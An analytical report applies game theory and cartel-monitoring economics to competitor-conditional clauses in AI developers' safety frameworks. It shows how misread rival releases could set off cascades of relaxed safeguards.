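# Misreading rival AI releases: imperfect monitoring and the spread of relaxed safeguards

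## Safety clauses that depend on a rival's conduct

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards are required for which model capabilities. Under some of these policies, a developer may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. The developer must therefore judge what its rival has done, but AI developers learn about each other's releases late and incompletely. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s in cartels, whose members suspect one another of giving secret discounts and sometimes start a price war when no one has given any.

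### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because it contains both the ordinary rules and the exception. OpenAI tracks model capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. For each area it sets capability thresholds beyond which a model could add meaningfully to the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model crosses the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives real help to novices trying to create a known threat. It crosses the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

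Safeguards are measures that stop such a capability from doing damage. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for users who get around the refusals, restrict access to trusted people, and tighten security around the model. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and already during development if the model reaches the Critical one. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of compute. Two weeks later, in September 2026, the company placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without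 a person guiding each step.

The exception is a competitor-conditional clause, which lets a developer change its own requirements because of what a rival has done. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirms that the risk has changed and meets some further conditions. The rationale is reasonable. If a rival's unguarded model already shows novices how to obtain a pathogen, a second company's refusal to help them does little to protect the public and may drive away customers.

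Suppose developer A reads developer B's new release as unsafe. B's misuse monitoring is strong, but its short system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards) leaves most of it out. A invokes its clause and drops some of its own checks. B now sees a rival with a dangerous model and fewer safeguards. B knows it never relaxed anything, so it sees A's step as a plain breach, invokes the same clause in its own policy, and relaxes too. Both companies have entered a relaxation phase, a period of lowered safeguards, although neither had done what the clause is meant to address. A cascade is a sequence like this one, in which one developer's relaxation, real or only perceived, sets off another's. A developer that wanted to relax anyway can also invoke the clause without believing its rival did wrong. This is pretextual invocation, and from outside it can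 look the same as an honest mistake.

### The game between two developers

A small game models the incentives. In each period, such as a round of model releases, A and B choose at the same time whether to keep or relax their safeguards. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B keeps safeguards | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 1, 1 | −ℓ, 1+g |
| **A relaxes** | 1+g, −ℓ | 0, 0 |

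Here g is the extra gain from relaxing safeguards while the rival keeps its own, through lower costs, an earlier launch or customers who dislike refusals. ℓ is the loss to a developer that keeps its safeguards while the rival relaxes. Both are positive. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) reduces games of this type to g and ℓ by shifting and rescaling all payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A payoff of 0 therefore means a developer is as well off as when both relax, which may still be very profitable.

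This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps its safeguards, A earns 1+g by relaxing its own and 1 by keeping them. If B relaxes, A earns 0 by relaxing and −ℓ by keeping. Relaxing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both relax and earn 0 when they could have earned 1 each by keeping their safeguards.

In July 2026 the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the labs' situation over the pace of development. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international mechanism to slow it, and the signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any one lab from slowing alone. The prisoner's dilemma describes safeguards less well than speed. A developer that relaxes its safeguards may face lawsuits, regulators or customers who leave. If those costs outweigh the savings, g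 is negative and there is no dilemma, because the developer has no reason to relax while its rival keeps safeguards in place. Competitor-conditional clauses are some evidence that developers do not count on the costs being that high.

Developers meet each other release after release, and repetition changes the sum, because a player can make its future conduct depend on what the other does today. A trigger strategy is a rule of this sort: cooperate until a specified signal appears, then stop cooperating for a set time or for good. Take the harshest version, in which A keeps its safeguards until B relaxes once and from then on relaxes for ever. How much B minds depends on its discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. If B always keeps, it collects 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−δ). If B relaxes, it collects 1+g now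 and 0 ever after. Keeping is at least as good when

1/(1−δ) ≥ 1+g, or equivalently δ ≥ g/(1+g).

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give this condition for lasting cooperation between players who see each other's actions perfectly. B must value the next period at least half as much as the present one when g = 1, and at least 0.8 times as much when g = 4. Meeting the condition makes it possible for both developers to keep their safeguards but does not guarantee it. If each expects the other to relax in every period, both will do so, however patient they are.

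The discount factor can also be read as the probability that the game continues for another round, which is how laboratory experiments usually implement it. Both readings are a problem when applied to AI, because a developer that expects one company to win the race permanently within two years has little to lose in later rounds.

A delay in detection also weakens the threat. The detection lag is the time between a developer's act and its rivals learning of it. If B can relax for L periods before A responds, B earns 1+g in each of them, and the same comparison gives a stricter condition, δ^L ≥ g/(1+g). With g = 1 and a lag of four periods, the discount factor B needs rises from 0.5 to about 0.84.

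### What each developer can observe

The analysis so far assumes that A always finds out eventually what B did. In practice, A has only a signal, such as a system card, test results or an incident report. A false alarm is a signal that B has relaxed its safeguards when it has not, and a miss is a real relaxation that the signal fails to show. Under perfect monitoring, a trigger never goes off between two developers that both keep their safeguards, so its severity does them no harm. When signals contain errors, false alarms set off the trigger even though both developers have kept their safeguards.

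Aoyagi and colleagues set the error rate in their laboratory game at one in ten. When both players cooperate, the chance that both signals are correct is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per round, and the chance of ten rounds without a false alarm is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12 per cent. If two developers had signals of that quality and each was ready to relax its safeguards at the first bad one, they would more likely than not be in a relaxation phase within four rounds, even if both had kept their safeguards in place until then. They could demand more proof before reacting, but the more they demanded, the more often they would miss real relaxations and the more tempting it would be to relax in secret.

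Who sees the error also matters. Under public monitoring, all players see the same imperfect signal, as when an independent evaluator publishes its tests of B's model. If the tests indicate a problem, both developers know it and can predict each other's reaction. Under private monitoring, each player sees its own signal and does not know what the others saw. A may have run its own tests on B's model or heard something from a former B employee. If A then relaxes its safeguards, B cannot connect that step with anything B did. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the mathematical difficulty of such games to this lack of common information.

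Aoyagi and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma. Suppose A is sure that B is keeping its safeguards and would relax them if A appeared to relax its own. A bad signal about B must then be noise, and B does not know that A received it. Reacting would probably cause the breakdown A feared, so A does better to ignore the signal. But if A ignores every bad signal, B can relax its safeguards without facing a response.

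AI releases produce both public and private signals. OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations and, for models beyond the High threshold, information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise these disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety. Rivals all read the same summary, and each fills the gaps from whatever else it knows.

### Stigler's secret price cuts

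Economists first studied the monitoring problem in cartels. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, began with sellers that have agreed on a high price. Any seller that can secretly undercut the agreement earns more than by honouring it, so the group has to enforce its price, which for Stigler basically means detecting cheating. A discount to a single large buyer leaves no public trace, so the other sellers have only their own sales to look at and must guess from missing customers whether somebody cheated.

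*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (Carlton and Peltzman, 2010) uses dice to show why a seller can struggle to tell a partner's cheating from bad luck. Six sellers charge the same price, and sixty buyers each roll a die every week to choose one of them. A seller averages ten sales a week, but by chance alone it makes fewer than ten in about half of all weeks, and several poor weeks in a row are not unusual. A seller that accuses its partners too early may start a costly price war for no reason, but if it waits for more data, a real cheat keeps the profits.

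Stigler turned the guess into a statistical rule. In his model, a seller infers cheating when it loses more old customers than average by one standard deviation and a particular rival gains more of them than its expected share by the same margin. Chance alone produces that combination about 10 per cent of the time. With five sellers, twenty established buyers and a 95 per cent chance that each buyer returns to its usual supplier, a price-cutter can take extra business equal to 11.4 per cent of average sales from any one rival before that rival infers cheating. With 400 buyers, the figure drops to 1.9 per cent. This is discouraging for AI, because a developer can judge its rival by only a few major releases a year, far fewer than hundreds of orders.

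Cheating is harder to hide when it involves more customers. Stigler supposed that a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about each discount. A seller that gives discounts to 100 customers then has a 63 per cent chance of being discovered, and with 1,000 customers discovery is practically certain. By the same logic, a developer that weakens its model's refusals for millions of users cannot hide this for long, though it might be able to hide cuts to its internal monitoring.

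In modern terms, Stigler's sellers face private monitoring. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, firms instead share a signal, the market price. *Game Theory and Industrial Organization* (Bagwell and Wolinsky, 2002) explains that price wars still occur because a firm cannot tell whether a low price comes from weak demand or from a rival's extra output.

### Who pays when cooperation breaks down

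Cartels and safety policies differ in who suffers from a breakdown. A price war lowers prices for customers. Carlton and Peltzman therefore treat poor information among sellers as good for buyers, because when sellers can quickly learn each other's prices, undercutting the cartel is unprofitable and prices stay high. When developers relax their safeguards together, people outside the game bear the risk. The table includes only the two developers' payoffs, so the deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm count only to the extent that the companies expect to lose from them. A relaxation phase could therefore do great harm to the public while barely affecting the developers, who will tend to spend less on avoiding false alarms than the public would want.

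Developers cannot always repair the damage from relaxed safeguards by restoring them, as cartel members can by restoring the old price. OpenAI tracks only capabilities whose severe harms would be immediate or beyond remedy. Restoring safeguards does not undo such a harm if it occurred while they were relaxed.

Good monitoring between labs thus mostly helps the public, unlike in a cartel, though an agreement to keep safeguards can also hold back products. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), lawyers have warned that coordination among the large labs could count as a restriction of output under American competition law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to consider an exemption for safety work; Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, thinks none is necessary. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI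 developer Cohere, suspects that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could serve to preserve their lead. If he is right, this cooperation hurts customers much as a cartel does, and whether the public gains on balance depends on how much danger the safeguards remove.

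## What the published clauses say and what they leave undefined

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts its clause about competitors under the heading "Marginal risk", meaning the risk that a release adds to what already exists. The clause applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system at the High or Critical threshold without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same capability area. A rival's poorly safeguarded cybersecurity model would therefore give OpenAI no grounds for relaxing its biology safeguards.

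This trigger is wider than the one in OpenAI's post announcing the framework, which mentioned only a rival that releases a high-risk system. The framework also covers a rival that develops one. The wider version is defensible because a Critical model can do damage before anyone outside the company developing it uses it. But outsiders can examine a released model, for example by reading its system card and testing its answers. They may learn about a model still in development only through a leak or an accident, so the clause also applies where OpenAI's information is worst.

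The comparison is also uneven because it sets a rival's actual safeguards against OpenAI's commitments, which OpenAI's own practice may not meet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed that the company's monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of models with tools. Constantin reported that no monitoring was running on the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rival with the same gap could have fallen short of OpenAI's commitments while matching its practice.

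### The conditions OpenAI sets itself

Besides confirming the lapse, OpenAI must judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI sets no standard of proof for "rigorously confirm". Suppose that 5 per cent of rival releases involve a real lapse and that signals are wrong one time in ten in either direction, the error rate in Aoyagi and colleagues' laboratory game. After one bad signal, the chance that the rival really lapsed is

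(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

A second bad signal raises the chance to 81 per cent and a third to 97 per cent, if their errors are independent. Errors in signals about a single release often aren't independent, because a tester and a journalist may both rely on the same thin system card. A policy could state how sure the company has to be or how many separate sources it needs, but version 2 does neither.

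The two texts also differ on what OpenAI has to confirm. Under the framework, it must confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI promised to confirm that "the risk landscape has actually changed". A rival that released such a system to ten customers might meet the framework's test without changing the risk landscape.

The condition on overall risk depends on the word "meaningfully". OpenAI makes the assessment itself, after the rival's conduct has already raised the danger. It does not explain whether it assesses small adjustments together or separately. If each of ten adjustments raised the risk by 2 per cent, OpenAI could consider each one negligible, yet together they would raise it by 22 per cent.

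The duty to stay more protective is the strongest part of the clause. If two developers invoked such clauses against each other and protection could be measured on a single scale, they could not both comply, because each would need stronger safeguards than the other. Both could believe they were complying only if at least one had misjudged the other. With accurate information, one would have to raise its safeguards again. In practice there is no single scale. One developer's models may refuse harmful requests more reliably while the other controls access more tightly, so each can honestly call its own safeguards more protective.

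OpenAI does not specify in the clause who confirms a rival's lapse, so its general rules on decisions presumably apply. Under those rules, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The group may consult independent experts but doesn't have to. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members and makes the final decision, with or without the group's involvement. The board can reverse that decision. The person who decides whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards is therefore also responsible for the company's competitive position.

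Outsiders would have little information for checking the decision. OpenAI promises supporting information for its claim to be more protective, but not for its finding about the rival or its assessment of overall risk. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to ask the rival what safeguards it has, though this would be an easy way to catch a false alarm.

The clause has no expiry date and no procedure for returning to the old level of safeguards. OpenAI reviews the whole framework at least once a year, but it does not commit to rechecking the rival whose lapse justified the adjustment. It does say it will "keep" its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, which suggests a continuing obligation to improve if the rival does. This is only a partial remedy because OpenAI would have to notice the improvement, and a company that has just gained from weaker requirements has little incentive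 to look for it.

### Rivals in ordinary release decisions

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. When a model reaches a threshold, the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the planned safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. One factor is "the baseline risk from other deployments", which the group judges from rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

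OpenAI does not state whether a high baseline calls for more care or less. If the group asks how much a new release adds to existing dangers, a reckless competitor makes the same OpenAI model look less harmful, and weaker safeguards may then seem sufficient.

The clause's conditions do not apply here, so the group does not have to rigorously confirm a lapse, announce that a rival's conduct affected its view, or stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary. Because the group looks for public evidence, it can easily mistake a rival that has not described its strong safeguards for one with weak safeguards. This is the same mistake as in the earlier example of the short system card, and here it could affect a decision without anyone outside OpenAI knowing that a rival had influenced it.

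The table compares the two provisions with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law.

| | Marginal-risk clause | Baseline-risk review | Legal framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Triggering event** | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rivals have deployed models that crossed a threshold | No competitor trigger |
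| **Evidence** | "Rigorous" confirmation, without a standard of proof | Rivals' deployments and public evidence of their safeguards | A justification for each material change |
| **Who decides** | Not specified; under the general rules, the chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | OpenAI's legal team runs the update process; a board committee and the Irish subsidiary's board oversee material changes |
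| **What outsiders can check** | The acknowledgement, and information behind the claim to be more protective | The published reasoning, possibly redacted | A public changelog |
| **Return to the old level** | No date or procedure | A new assessment for later covered releases | No specific rule; an assessment of the framework at least every 12 months |

### Two honest readings of one release

OpenAI does not define the key phrase "comparable safeguards". Its appendix shows that a definition is hard to write because a developer can rely on refusals, monitoring or restricted access, alone or in combination. OpenAI also calls the measures it lists illustrative.

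In a hypothetical case, Developer B releases a biology model to 400 laboratories whose identities it has verified. The model rarely refuses requests, because researchers need frank answers. B's system card describes the identity checks at length but covers monitoring in two sentences. An outside team then reports that it gained access through a borrowed account and that the model gave a novice useful but incomplete help with a known biological threat.

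One reviewer at OpenAI finds B's safeguards comparable because restricted access is a recognised safeguard, 400 laboratories are a much smaller danger than millions of anonymous users, and one borrowed account does not prove that the checks are bad. Her colleague disagrees because B has a single barrier, the outside team got past it, and nothing in the system card shows that anyone would have noticed. She is comparing how much harm each company's users could do, while he is comparing the protections one by one. OpenAI's wording permits both methods, and the reviewers could not choose between them by testing B's model further.

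They may also disagree about whether the model is High. OpenAI's threshold in biology is meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and incomplete instructions may or may not qualify. OpenAI has treated some of its own models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. That approach is cautious for its own models but not for a rival's. Classifying B's model as High on thin evidence makes it easier to find that B has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and therefore easier for OpenAI to relax its own. A cautious reading of the clause would require stronger proof about a competitor's model than about one's own. The phrase "rigorously confirm" suggests this, but OpenAI does not state it explicitly.

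The comparison can barely be made at the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed that version 2 leaves the responses to Critical capabilities unspecified. OpenAI committed instead to halt further development until it had determined which safeguards would be sufficient. Read literally, this means a rival that kept developing a Critical model would fall short of OpenAI's commitment whatever safeguards it used. A more sensible reading would compare the rival with the safeguards OpenAI eventually adopted, but these were not in the framework when OpenAI wrote the clause.

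### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite in a post on 18 August 2026, when Astra was close to that level. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together the safeguards used in training and deployment and to better reflect future models. It did not mention the competitor clause in the post.

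Astra reached the Critical level before the new version of OpenAI's framework was ready. When OpenAI announced the classification on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 framework. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research to external release. No new version of the framework appears to have come out by the end of November, which would leave the 2025 clause in force.

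OpenAI designed the clause for conditions that no longer hold. In April 2025 the company had no Critical models, and a rival's Critical system was a remote possibility. By September 2026 OpenAI had a Critical model, whose safeguards it had described in a separate announcement. A rewritten framework could use those safeguards as the standard for judging rivals, drop the clause, narrow it to releases, or keep the present wording and its gaps.

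### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic started from a stricter position. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original policy of September 2023. That policy defined capability levels and matched each to the protections that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level.

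Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. However, the 2024 and 2025 versions also included a provision that tied Anthropic's required safeguards to what other developers did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed the company's commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new version has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in version 3.4 of July 2026.

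OpenAI's clause requires it to judge whether a rival's safeguards are good enough. A developer that pauses only while it is well ahead instead has to judge how capable its rivals' best models are, including unreleased ones. If the developer overestimates them, it continues when it should have paused. This error works like a false alarm about safeguards, though the developer is mistaken only about how close the rival is. If the developer underestimates them, it pauses and may lose its lead.

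A lead condition can also fail without any misreading. When two developers are about level, neither has a significant lead, so a rule of this kind would excuse both from pausing at the same time. That is the normal situation in a close race, whereas OpenAI's clause is an exception that has no effect while rivals behave well. However, one bad headline is less likely to trigger a lead condition, because a developer's estimate of its position rests on many tests and releases and does not usually change overnight.

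In the post introducing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned a good deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it. It wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.0 provides for regular Risk Reports and external review, with sections on how reviewers are chosen and what access they receive. Depending on how much Anthropic redacts, the reports and reviews could give rivals a better public signal than a system card written by the developer alone. Even so, Anthropic would still have promised less than it did under the old pledge.

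Repeated revision makes any such reading harder. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months, so a competitor that notices a change in Anthropic's conduct first has to work out which version applied at the time, and whether the company departed from its policy or had already amended it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap treats the speed of research separately from the safeguards on a particular model, and Anthropic plans a policy on research speed by mid-January 2027.

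### The dispute over a race to the bottom

OpenAI justifies its clause by arguing that a rival's unguarded system could significantly raise the danger to the world and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that danger. In the framework's changelog, the company describes the clause as clarifying its focus on marginal risk and as part of its approach to reinforcing responsible practices across the industry.

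The argument is strongest when the two models are close substitutes. It is weaker when OpenAI's model is more capable, easier to use or available to more people, because much of the danger then still depends on OpenAI's own safeguards, despite the rival's lapse. The condition on overall risk should exclude these cases if OpenAI assesses its own model's contribution honestly.

Critics objected as soon as the framework appeared, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected their reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, an article for *Fortune*. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the line about rivals signaled a coming race to the bottom and showed that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone". He believed competitive pressure governs OpenAI's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks,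 said the race to the bottom was speeding up. He accused the AI companies of openly racing to build systems they could not control despite admitting the risks.

Tegmark's statement concerns the race in general and does not address the clause's conditions. The article includes no response from OpenAI, but the framework contains a partial one. OpenAI commits to remaining more protective than the other developer "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". This rules out simply copying a careless rival but still allows a large reduction, since a company with excellent safeguards could give up most of them and remain ahead of a competitor that has almost none. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent such a reduction.

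Goldman and Kahn summarised the clause more broadly than OpenAI had written it. They wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, and only later in the article quoted the requirement that the rival lack comparable safeguards. Competitors may learn about a policy from press summaries as well as from its text, and a rival that believed the broader version would expect OpenAI to relax its safeguards even in response to careful releases.

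Several other experts were more favourable, praising OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily and for its clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see a new version but criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given further training). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was concerned about companies changing their standards just as their models approached the risks in question. She also objected to developers releasing models without the documentation they had promised, which matters for the clause because rivals need it to compare safeguards.

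InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in a late 2026 proposal for common safety standards, OpenAI cited its recent pause in training as the kind of decision it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A company without that knowledge can hardly confirm with any rigour that a particular rival has fallen short, which is an argument against relying on the clause.

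OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed a set level of capability. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from being at a competitive disadvantage. Such standards would also let rivals agree in advance on what "comparable" means. But InfoCom notes that the proposal doesn't specify how the limits would be enforced. It also relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges is difficult to compare between laboratories.

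### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) mainly regulates disclosure. OpenAI's legal framework, the document the act requires, commits the company to publishing material changes and its justifications for them within 30 days of making them. A developer can therefore still lower its safeguards, but it has to explain the change afterwards. The deadline limits rivals' detection lag for changes to the text, but they may see the new conduct up to a month before they get the explanation.

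OpenAI's commitment to publish within 30 days covers updates to its legal framework, but the competitor clause is in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. If OpenAI relaxed one of those additional practices, it might not have to amend the legal document. Outsiders would then depend on the clause's own promise of a public acknowledgement, which has no deadline.

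European rules go further because they concern the level of risk as well as its disclosure. The same legal framework serves as OpenAI's public summary of its safety measures under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. The document has no exception for a rival's conduct, so relaxing safeguards under the competitor clause would not release OpenAI from this commitment for a model within the document's scope. The document also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

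OpenAI's own judgement of what is acceptable largely determines how high that floor is. The company sets capability tiers that closely follow the High and Critical thresholds, then considers the likelihood and scale of harm. Its assessments may draw on market analyses and on insights from other deployed models, so a rival's release could still influence the result. If OpenAI finds that it has not adhered to the code, it commits to draft and carry out a plan to correct this. The competitor clause contains no equivalent obligation if OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and later finds that it was responding to a false alarm.

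## The Green–Porter model of price wars, applied to safety clauses

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that firms in a cartel that cannot see each other's conduct may have to start a price war from time to time even though none of them has cheated, because the prospect of these wars keeps them from cheating. Such a war is equivalent to a developer relaxing its safeguards after a false alarm, though the developer's mistake seems avoidable.

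In James Friedman's earlier model, members of a cartel respond to any suspected cheating by competing for ever after. A drop in price reveals cheating with certainty, so the threat deters everyone and no price war ever happens. Real industries do have price wars, and many economists took them as evidence that the firms had tried to form a cartel and failed. Some concluded that the authorities had no need to intervene in such industries. Green and Porter objected that a working cartel can have price wars too.

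### How the cartel works

In the model, several firms sell an identical product, and each chooses how much to produce in every period. The market price depends on their total output and on a demand shock, a random number that multiplies the price and averages 1. Each firm sees the price but not the shock or the other firms' output, so it can't tell whether a low price comes from weak demand or from rivals producing more.

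The firms start by restricting their output to keep the price high. If the market price falls below a trigger price they have settled on, they all raise output to the competitive level for T periods, whatever prices do in the meantime, and then restrict it again. The competitive level is the Cournot equilibrium, in which each firm produces its most profitable amount given what the others produce. Every firm earns less there than in the cartel, but none can do better by changing only its own output.

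Write M for a firm's expected profit in a normal period, C for its profit in a price war, F for the probability that the price falls below the trigger, and δ for the discount factor. At the start of a normal period, the firm's expected profits are worth

V = C/(1−δ) + (M−C) / (1−δ + δ(1−δ^T)F).

The left-hand term is what the firm would earn by competing forever. The right-hand term is what the cartel adds, and it shrinks as price wars become longer or more frequent.

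A firm that produces a little more than its share earns more today, but it also pushes the price down and so makes a price war more likely. The cartel is stable when the two effects balance:

extra profit today = δ(1−δ^T) × (rise in F) × (V − C/(1−δ)).

When this holds for every firm, none of them ever overproduces. Each firm knows the others' costs and can work out that restricting output is best for them too, so it can infer that a low price reflects weak demand rather than a rival's overproduction. The firms start the price war anyway because, according to Green and Porter, they all understand its purpose. If low prices had no consequences, restricting output would no longer be in any firm's interest.

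Bagwell and Wolinsky prove that such wars must occur, using a simpler version with two firms that set prices. With probability α, there are no customers in a period. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether customers stayed away or its rival undercut it. If both firms kept their prices high after every period without sales, either could undercut the other and take the whole market without being punished. Some periods without sales must therefore start a price war, and since customers sometimes stay away by chance, firms will end up in one even when neither has undercut the other. The cartel can survive if α is no more than 1 − 1/(2δ), which is about 44 per cent when δ = 0.9.

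### Relaxation phases instead of price wars

The two developers from the earlier example can play the same game with safeguards. As before, each gets 1 if both keep their safeguards and 0 if both relax them, and a developer that relaxes alone gets 1+g. After every round, both see the same signal, such as an independent evaluator's report on the industry. The signal is bad with probability p if both kept their safeguards and with a higher probability q if one of them relaxed, so the false-alarm rate is p and the miss rate is 1−q. A bad signal starts a relaxation phase of T rounds, after which both restore their safeguards.

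Let V be the value to a developer of being in a round where both keep their safeguards. It earns 1 now. With probability 1−p the signal is good and the next round is worth V again. With probability p the phase begins, pays nothing for T rounds, and is followed by V:

V = 1 + δ(1−p)V + pδ^(T+1)V, so V = 1 / (1−δ + pδ(1−δ^T)).

This is Green and Porter's formula with M = 1, C = 0 and F = p. A phase that begins next round costs each developer δ(1−δ^T)V in today's terms. By relaxing once, B gains g and makes the phase more likely by q−p. Keeping its safeguards is at least as good for B when

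g ≤ δ(q−p)(1−δ^T)V.

A longer phase deters more strongly, but developers also lose more from each false alarm, so they do best with the shortest phase that satisfies the condition. The table shows this length for δ = 0.9, g = 0.5 and q = 0.5. Here g = 0.5 means that relaxing alone yields 50% more than cooperating, and q = 0.5 means that half of all lapses produce a bad signal.

| False-alarm rate p | Shortest phase T that works | Value V | Share of rounds with relaxed safeguards |
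|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 9.2 | 9% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 8.5 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 4 | 6.2 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 6 | 4.9 | 60% |
| 0.30 | none | 0 | 100% |

At p = 0.05, a phase of one round makes the right-hand side of the condition 0.39, which is less than the gain of 0.5 from relaxing. Two rounds raise it to 0.71, which is enough. A false alarm then occurs once in 20 rounds on average and is followed by two rounds of relaxed safeguards, so the developers spend 2 rounds in 22 relaxed. At p = 0.2, three rounds give only 0.49, just under the gain from relaxing, so the phase has to last four. False alarms then occur once in five rounds on average, and safeguards are relaxed for 4 rounds in 9.

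In every row but the last, neither developer lapses during normal rounds, so all the relaxation comes from false alarms. As p rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the developers lose a third of the value of cooperating, and the public's exposure to relaxed safeguards rises almost fivefold.

Above a false-alarm rate of about 0.30, no phase is long enough, not even a permanent one. Substituting V into the condition shows why:

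g(1−δ) ≤ δ(1−δ^T)(q − (1+g)p).

The right-hand side is positive only if q is greater than (1+g)p. With g = 0.5, a lapse must make a bad signal more than one and a half times as likely as it is otherwise. If the signal is less informative than that, longer phases and more patient developers do not help. Setting q = 1 and g = 1 gives Bagwell and Wolinsky's limit on α, since undercutting in their model always leaves the rival without sales and doubles the cheating firm's profit.

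The rate of missed lapses also matters, even though no lapses occur in equilibrium. If the signal detected 90 per cent of lapses instead of 50, with false alarms still at 20 per cent, a phase of one round would suffice and the relaxed share would fall from 44 to 17 per cent. Increasing the temptation, g, has the opposite effect. If g doubled to 1 with the original signal, cooperation would be impossible.

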